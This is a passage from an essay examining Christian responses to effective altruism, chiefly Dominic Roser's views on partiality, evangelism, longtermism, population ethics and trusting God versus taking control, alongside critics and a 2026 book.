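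This is persuasive about money, since people spend far more on friends than on distant strangers. But it doesn't establish how far to go, and people can also err in the opposite direction. In their *Book Review* in *Faith & Economics*, the reviewers write that someone who loves helping malaria victims abroad but hates their next-door neighbour might be a good effective altruist but not a good Christian.

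Roser offers practical advice in *Four steps for toning down partiality* (2019), which EACH's agenda credits to him. He says friends can have a picnic instead of going out for lunch, and give a homemade card instead of an expensive present. He would allow special treatment for close family, close friends and perhaps one's local church, but is doubtful about favouring compatriots or even the worldwide body of Christians. For the few readers who have more than enough friends, he suggests having fewer. In *Ten Arguments*, he also tells donors not to insist on a personal relationship with the people they help, because other things, such as surviving childbirth, matter too.

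The philosopher Mara-Daria Cojocaru argues in the 2022 volume that this attitude to relationships overlooks what people learn from them. She accepts EA as sensible where people agree on what is good, but she thinks people need partial relationships to learn what is good. Drawing on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, she distinguishes a public sphere, where simple ideas of the good are enough, from a private one, where we learn what is good for someone only by looking closely at that person.

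Her objection hardly applies to a donation to fight malaria, since nobody needs a close friendship to know that a child is better off alive. It is a stronger objection to the advice about having fewer friends. Someone who drops old friends to save time may become worse at noticing what people need, and counting the hours saved would not reveal this. Still, Roser thinks relationships are an important and neglected subject. In another forum comment, he finds it "curious" that effective altruists say so little about them, given that they are a key determinant of happiness, but he finds it harder to see what anyone could do about the problem.

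### Comparing causes

Roser was judging friendship by importance, tractability and neglectedness, the three standards that the 2026 book recommends for choosing a cause. Christians for Impact's *Start a Book Club* summarises the reason for using them as "if all people are equal, all causes are not". Once readers have chosen a cause, the three authors tell them to compare organisations using research on what each achieves.

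Imagine a disease that affects ten million people, on which the world spends a billion francs a year. If doubling the spending would cure a tenth of the patients, the extra billion would cure a million people, at 1,000 francs each. A second disease is just as bad for those who have it, but affects only a million people and receives ten million francs a year. It is also harder to treat, so doubling the spending would cure only 5 percent. But that is 50,000 people for ten million francs, or 200 francs each. The second disease is less important and less tractable, yet a donor's money does five times as much good there because so few others are paying. (The figures are invented, and they assume that a small donation cures its proportional share of patients.)

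Global poverty does well on such comparisons and is the least controversial cause for the three authors' readers. The authors recommend charities based in poorer countries, where money goes further. The Thing of Things reviewer thinks Christians and secular effective altruists agree most on global health, and describes a friend who gives to the Against Malaria Foundation for a different reason. She opposes abortion and believes the charity is the most cost-effective way to prevent miscarriages.

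Roser finds the clearest biblical support for partiality in the case of animals. Jesus tells his disciples that they are worth more than many sparrows. But Roser points out that this implies sparrows matter too, and that God feeds the animals and includes them in his covenant after the flood. He rejects today's mass exploitation of animals, partly because its environmental effects also harm people. He thinks Christians could value some creatures more highly than Peter Singer does. If oysters feel nothing, a utilitarian would have no reason to care about them for their own sake, but a Christian may believe that God values every creature.

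Roser also suggests that Christians could join utilitarians in turning their attention from farm animals to wild ones, because God's command to care for creation covers more than not mistreating livestock. In the verse he cites, Genesis 1:28, God tells humans to subdue the earth and rule over the animals, so reading it as a call to relieve the suffering of wild animals takes a good deal of interpretation. A donor choosing between helping hens and helping children would also need to know how much more a person is worth than an animal. Jesus says that people are worth more than many sparrows, but neither he nor Roser says how many. The 2026 book has little detail on animals, according to the Thing of Things reviewer, who had hoped for a fuller argument from the Christian belief that only humans are made in God's image.

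### Evangelism

Secular effective altruists see no value in making more people Christian, but many Christians think few things could matter more. If heaven is infinitely good, a simple calculation implies that even a tiny chance of bringing one person there is worth more than any number of malaria nets. EACH's agenda includes the question of whether evangelism therefore "swamps" every other cause.

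The 2026 book resists that conclusion in two ways. It argues that conversion is less tractable than feeding or vaccinating people, because it depends more on God and less on human planning. It also proposes a division of labour in which large-scale strategies for saving souls are more God's job than ours. The Thing of Things reviewer found this the least convincing part of the book, arguing that effective altruists already work on problems where success is hard to measure, such as preserving American democracy, and that God might choose a particular person as the means of someone's conversion.

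The reviewer is right about tractability, and there is a more basic problem. If the benefit is infinite, a lower chance of achieving it still leaves the expected benefit infinite, so the calculation doesn't change. The argument has to rest on the division of labour, or on the simpler point, which the reviewer accepts, that the Bible commands Christians to help the poor as well as to spread the gospel. In his chapter, Roser suggests that weighing salvation against food may be beyond human reasoning, in which case God would have to provide the practical guidance.

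Roser also writes that if respect for people's free choices is key, and if missionary work should be measured at all, its success should depend on how widely Christians offer the good news, not on how many people accept it. This would remove the incentive to pressure people into converting, but it fits poorly with his enthusiasm for results elsewhere. A missionary who hands leaflets to ten thousand uninterested commuters would do better on this measure than one who spends a year answering questions from a hundred people who want to know more.

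### Charity and the causes of poverty

Kathryn Muyskens, another contributor to the 2022 volume, doubts that any choice of charity would be enough. She argues that donations can't end systemic inequality, and that a focus on charity may even contribute to it. She also thinks that cost-benefit analysis and randomised trials, which compare people who receive help with similar people who don't, can give a biased picture of harm. She proposes a kind of asceticism, or self-denial for a higher good, that tackles the root causes of injustice. It includes ethical consumerism, which means refusing to buy goods that depend on injustice.

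The builder in the EACH post faces this choice, and on the post's figures ethical shopping would help one person where the alternative would help ten. But those figures count only the worker whom a single purchase would harm. Muyskens is interested in what happens when many buyers change an industry, which a calculation about one house can't measure. The EACH post doubts that most poverty has a culprit, since droughts, disease and history may explain much of it, but still holds that Christians have a strong duty to denounce the harm that powerful people do.

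On the EA Forum, Roser shows more interest in economic systems than his advice on giving would suggest. He has looked for good evidence on whether slower growth in rich countries would hurt or help the poor, and says he still doesn't know which literature to rely on. He thinks it unlikely that the world can end poverty and protect the planet while rich economies keep growing, but even less likely that it can if they shrink.

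The 2026 book concentrates on financial aid, but its authors admit, according to Publishers Weekly's review, that money doesn't always reach the systemic causes of social problems. So they advise readers to vote for what would do the most good globally and to choose careers that address such problems. Few people can give away millions, but most will work for about 80,000 hours and have some influence in their families, churches and workplaces. The book presents William Wilberforce, who campaigned in the British parliament against the slave trade, as one model for using influence. He is also a good example for Muyskens, because gifts to enslaved people, however well chosen, would have left the trade in place.

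## Where does he think Christian faith limits or challenges effective altruism?

Roser wants Christians to give consequences more weight, but he thinks they must stop short of full consequentialism. He gives two reasons in his 2022 chapter. The Bible contains a good deal of morality that is hard to restate as advice about outcomes. God may also have reserved for himself the task of bringing about some good outcomes, in which case it isn't people's job to promote them.

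### Rules, forgiveness and love

The Ten Commandments forbid particular kinds of action, such as killing and stealing, rather than simply telling people to bring about good results. The call to forgive assumes that people can wrong one another. A consequentialist can say that a thief made the world worse, but has trouble explaining why the theft wronged its victim in particular. God also respects people's choices in the Bible, even when those choices cause great harm. And Paul writes that someone who gave everything to the poor without love would still lack something essential.

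Roser accepts that some of this could have a hidden consequentialist rationale. A weekly day of rest and a general ban on killing probably both do people good. But he thinks there are so many such passages that explaining them all this way would be "a steep uphill battle". Paul's remark seems especially hard to explain in consequentialist terms, since the poor receive the same gifts whether or not the giver loves them. But his remark gives nobody a reason to donate less, or to a worse charity.

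Roser describes cases in which this limit would change what Christians do. If everyone has a right to subsistence, Christians might have to meet a few people's basic needs before giving many people something less important, even if the many would gain more in total. Respect for animals' rights might mean bringing far fewer of them into existence, so that people could treat the rest properly. But he finds the limits "surprisingly irrelevant" in practice, because feeding the hungry, treating depression and reducing factory farming matter with or without them. That is plausible for problems people face now, but less so for the far future, where his other limit could rule out a whole cause.

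### A division of labour with God

Many effective altruists are longtermists, who regard improving the very long-term future as a key moral priority today. Riedener explains the arithmetic behind this view in his own chapter of the 2022 volume. If humanity survives for another billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time and each living for a century, there will be 100 million billion future people. Raising the chance of that future by a millonth of a percentage point is then worth as much, in expected lives, as saving a billion people for certain, which is more than any malaria charity could achieve.

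Roser suggests that some good outcomes may not be humanity's responsibility. He argues that the Bible clearly tells people to relieve suffering and oppression, but less clearly to bring about good beyond that. God may have reserved the flourishing of the whole cosmos for himself, because he has plans for it, knows more than people do and has better motives. Setting the planet's long-term course could likewise be "distinctly God's business". Roser puts all this tentatively. EACH's research agenda lists two posts he wrote in 2019 about the far future, and treats the division of labour between God and humans as an open question.

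Preventing human extinction isn't clearly God's responsibility alone. A nuclear war that killed everyone would cause immense suffering, and Roser thinks people clearly have a mandate to relieve suffering. But his division of labour between God and humans might exclude the extra weight that longtermists give to people who would never be born if humanity died out.

That extra weight depends on population ethics, the branch of ethics that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, so adding a happy person improves the world just as making an existing person happier does. Roser finds no endorsement of this view in the Bible. He reads God's command to fill the earth in Genesis 1:28 as a target that people can meet, not a quantity to maximise. In a comment on the EA Forum, he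 adds that humanity has arguably met it.

If he is right, the verse doesn't support making the future as populous as possible. But it still counts against extinction, because an earth without people is no longer full.

Roser also suggests that population ethics may be beyond human understanding and that the best number of people is therefore for God to determine. He first tried out this idea in a 2012 blog post. But people can't leave the matter entirely to God, since couples have to decide whether to have children and governments influence their decisions. Roser himself has listed reasons to doubt the climate argument for having fewer children.

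On the forum, Roser argues that because both God and people act in the world, Christians should worry somewhat less about extinction than atheists do. But he also writes that the far future should "definitely receive more consideration than it typically does", and that he finds the subject extremely hard. In his forum comments, he mentions AI safety only in passing, as a challenge that effective altruists might rank above climate change.

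### Are future people our neighbours?

For Synowiec, a neighbour is anyone we can personally affect, and he doesn't think this includes people in the far future. We can't identify them or foresee most of what they will need. He imagines great-grandparents who made sacrifices to preserve their old mud hut for us. Their sacrifices would have been admirable but wasted. He also denies that shaping the future means personally affecting anyone. He suggests, for example, that the people who wiped out the dodo did not personally affect us.

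That last claim is doubtful. Someone who buries poison that leaks three hundred years later harms particular people, even though she can't know who they will be. A donor who pays for a malaria net doesn't know which child it will save either, yet Synowiec counts that child as her neighbour. His point about needs is stronger, but he makes an important exception to it, because future people need humanity not to die out. He compares those who recklessly endanger humanity to the robbers in the parable of the Good Samaritan, and thinks Christians should help prevent human-caused catastrophes. He also thinks they should keep the church going so that later generations can find salvation.

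Riedener reaches a stronger conclusion from the theology of Thomas Aquinas. He considers only extinction that humans cause themselves, with no other intelligence taking their place. Aquinas allowed individuals to remain childless but thought humanity as a whole had a duty to continue, so Riedener regards such an extinction as a complete and irreversible moral failure. It would also show pride, because humanity would have overestimated its mastery of its technology and made a decision about life and death that belongs to God. And creation would lose its most valuable part, the only bodily creatures made in God's image.

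Riedener's argument doesn't depend on how many people could live in the future, so he doesn't need the total view. He cites Genesis 1:28 as a command that self-inflicted extinction would break, whereas Roser thinks humanity may already have fulfilled it.

He concludes that avoiding extinction is a negative duty, like the duty not to kill, and that doing good elsewhere can't make up for neglecting it. He therefore thinks Christians have strong reasons to give money to reduce extinction risks rather than to relieve disasters. This conclusion is too strong for most donors. Humanity as a whole may be behaving, in Riedener's comparison, like a driver who speeds through a pedestrian crossing, but a nurse who donates to a malaria charity hasn't built any weapons. If she pays to restrain the people who have, she is helping others, and she can weigh that against other ways of helping.

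In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener also argues that we have reasons to care less about far-future people than about our contemporaries, because caring equally about both would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. He thinks this undermines the strongest versions of longtermism, but that we should plausibly still do much more for the far future than we do now.

The 2026 book, by three authors, is more welcoming to longtermism than Roser was in his chapter. According to *Book Club*, an invitation to read the book together, its chapter on careers also covers long-term impact. *Christians and effective altruism*, the Thing of Things review, quotes the authors drawing on the theologian N. T. Wright, who believes that God's new creation will fulfil human efforts to build a better world, not replace them. They infer that work on institutions and policies for future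 generations needn't be futile. They also suggest that a Christian may trust that humanity will survive and still work to prevent its extinction, since God may be using her to save it.

The reviewer thinks this second argument undermines effective altruism itself. If God would never let humanity die out, work to prevent extinction makes no difference to whether humanity survives. Someone who does the work anyway, because God might be using her, could justify almost any job the same way. This is a good objection to a Christian who is certain that humanity will survive, but Riedener shows why Christians shouldn't be certain. After the flood, God promises only that no flood will destroy all life again, and in Revelation the nations gather for battle shortly before the earth vanishes. A Christian who merely hopes that humanity will survive has ordinary reasons to work for it.

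Christians also disagree about what the expected return of Christ means for planning. *Christians should be longtermists* describes a video game player who sensibly spent all his gold because he knew which turn was the last. Christians don't know when Christ will return, so they shouldn't use up everything now. Synowiec draws nearly the opposite lesson, that the end could come tomorrow and invalidate any calculation about billions of years. But even if a Christian gave the billion-year future only one chance in a thousand, Riedener's billion lives would still be a million in expectation. To resist longtermism, Christians need to reject the way it counts future people or deny that the far future is their responsibility, the two possibilities Roser raises.

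### Control and surrender

Roser sees a deeper tension in the attitudes that effective altruists and Christians bring to doing good. Effective altruists try to take charge, while Christians are supposed to put things in God's hands. Effective altruists question their habits, use every available resource and assume that if people don't take responsibility, nobody will. Roser compares their attitude to that of an engineer who fine-tunes every button on a big machine, and the Christian attitude to that of children who trust their parents to lead them well.

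In the book of Judges, God has Gideon go to war with only 300 of the 32,000 men available. In Mark's Gospel, Jesus compares the kingdom of God to seed that sprouts and grows while the man who scattered it sleeps. Gideon's story is more awkward for effective altruists because he gives up soldiers he could have used, while the sower has done his part and couldn't make the seed grow by staying awake.

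Roser offers four possible reasons for surrendering control, and calls them all speculative. The first is that God has a better overview of the world than people do. The second is that some matters, such as how long humanity lasts, may be God's to decide, though Roser leaves this reason out of the shorter version he wrote for EACH's blog. Letting go may also protect the mental health of overambitious do-gooders. Finally, it may teach trust and humility, as when Gideon won with so few men that he could hardly boast about it. Roser suspects that something deeper than character training is involved, because the Bible describes people losing themselves to find God.

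Effective altruists can accept the point about mental health without any faith. God's better overview is harder to act on, because most Christians choosing a charity don't have explicit instructions as Gideon did. In his guest post for EACH, Richards asks how they can know what God wants. He is a charismatic, a Christian who expects the Holy Spirit to guide believers directly, and he thinks God calls people to do things that seem effective to no one, including themselves. But he has also seen people pass off their own desires as spiritual guidance to avoid accountability. He wants Christians to be accountable to both the Spirit and EA's measurements, but leaves open how they could do this.

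Roser gives two reasons for not exaggerating the tension between EA and trust in God. Christians also believe in planning, initiative and the use of reason, so the tension already exists within their faith. He also thinks that for most people, the realistic alternative to EA is doing the first good deed that presents itself, or giving as they always have, rather than trusting God. Moving from thoughtless to deliberate love is a step forward, even if entrusting the work to God would be a greater one.

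Christians might try to resolve the tension by acting like effective altruists while keeping a trustful attitude. Roser admits that this only eases the tension, because trust in God "must have some implications for our actions", but he doesn't specify them. In a footnote, Riedener calls this view "unstable". He thinks God's existence warrants either full caution or none at all, and that Christians should check their brakes as carefully as everyone else. A middle position is possible, because people often relax a little when they share a task with someone reliable. But they usually know which part the other person will do, and Roser can't tell Christians how much to leave to God.

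Roser's comparison with thoughtless giving doesn't answer a Christian who really practises such trust. Richards, for example, has plainly thought about his giving. He gives mostly to his local church, trusting that God has called him to it and to the community around it. He cites Jeremiah's advice to the exiles to seek the welfare of the city where God has sent them, and he points out that visiting the sick and prisoners requires being there. Roser himself ranks entrusting one's efforts to God above merely trying to control the results, so becoming more controlling could be a step backwards for a Christian who already has this trust.

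Roser's better answer is that Christians believe in planning too. A farmer who trusts God for the harvest can still choose good seed, and a donor can compare charities without believing that everything depends on her. This works as long as she thinks God has left the choice to her. If she believes God has told her to support a particular church, a cost-effectiveness estimate won't settle the matter, and she has to ask whether she heard him correctly.

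Richards also doubts that Christians and secular effective altruists want the same outcomes. Paul writes that suffering produces perseverance, character and hope, and that to die is gain. Richards concludes that Christians want death defeated, not just postponed, so they need their own account of what to maximise, including a relationship with God and life in a community. He still thinks relieving suffering is important. Paul was writing about what believers can gain from their own hardships, and this doesn't justify letting other people's children die of malaria.

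### What Christianity offers in return

At the end of his chapter, Roser briefly asks whether effective altruism might flourish more among Christians than in a secular setting. He thinks Christians have firmer grounds for altruism, because God commands it and because they can give out of gratitude for what they have received. They can also worry less about themselves because they trust God to look after them. That trust also makes them reluctant to take control, so it may make them less determined optimisers but more generous givers. Roser would probably accept that trade-off, because he thinks weak motivation is usually the main obstacle to doing good. For the same reason, he isn't much troubled that Christians are less committed than other effective altruists to consequentialism and impartiality.

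Roser also suggests, "perhaps controversially", that Christianity might support science more reliably in the long term than secular outlooks do. He concedes that superstition and extremism have often flourished in religious circles. But he thinks secular outlooks are vulnerable to nihilism and relativism, which could eventually weaken people's commitment to science. He gives no evidence for this prediction, and effective altruists, most of whom are secular, show little sign of losing interest in evidence.

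He also suggests grace as a way to live with failure. The reviewer in *Christians and effective altruism* says ambitious people particularly need such help because they set a higher goal each time they reach one, until they set one they can't achieve. Atheists can't rely on grace, but the reviewer thinks they can at least regard themselves with some of the wonder they feel at an octopus, even though an octopus can't understand the idea of a giving pledge.
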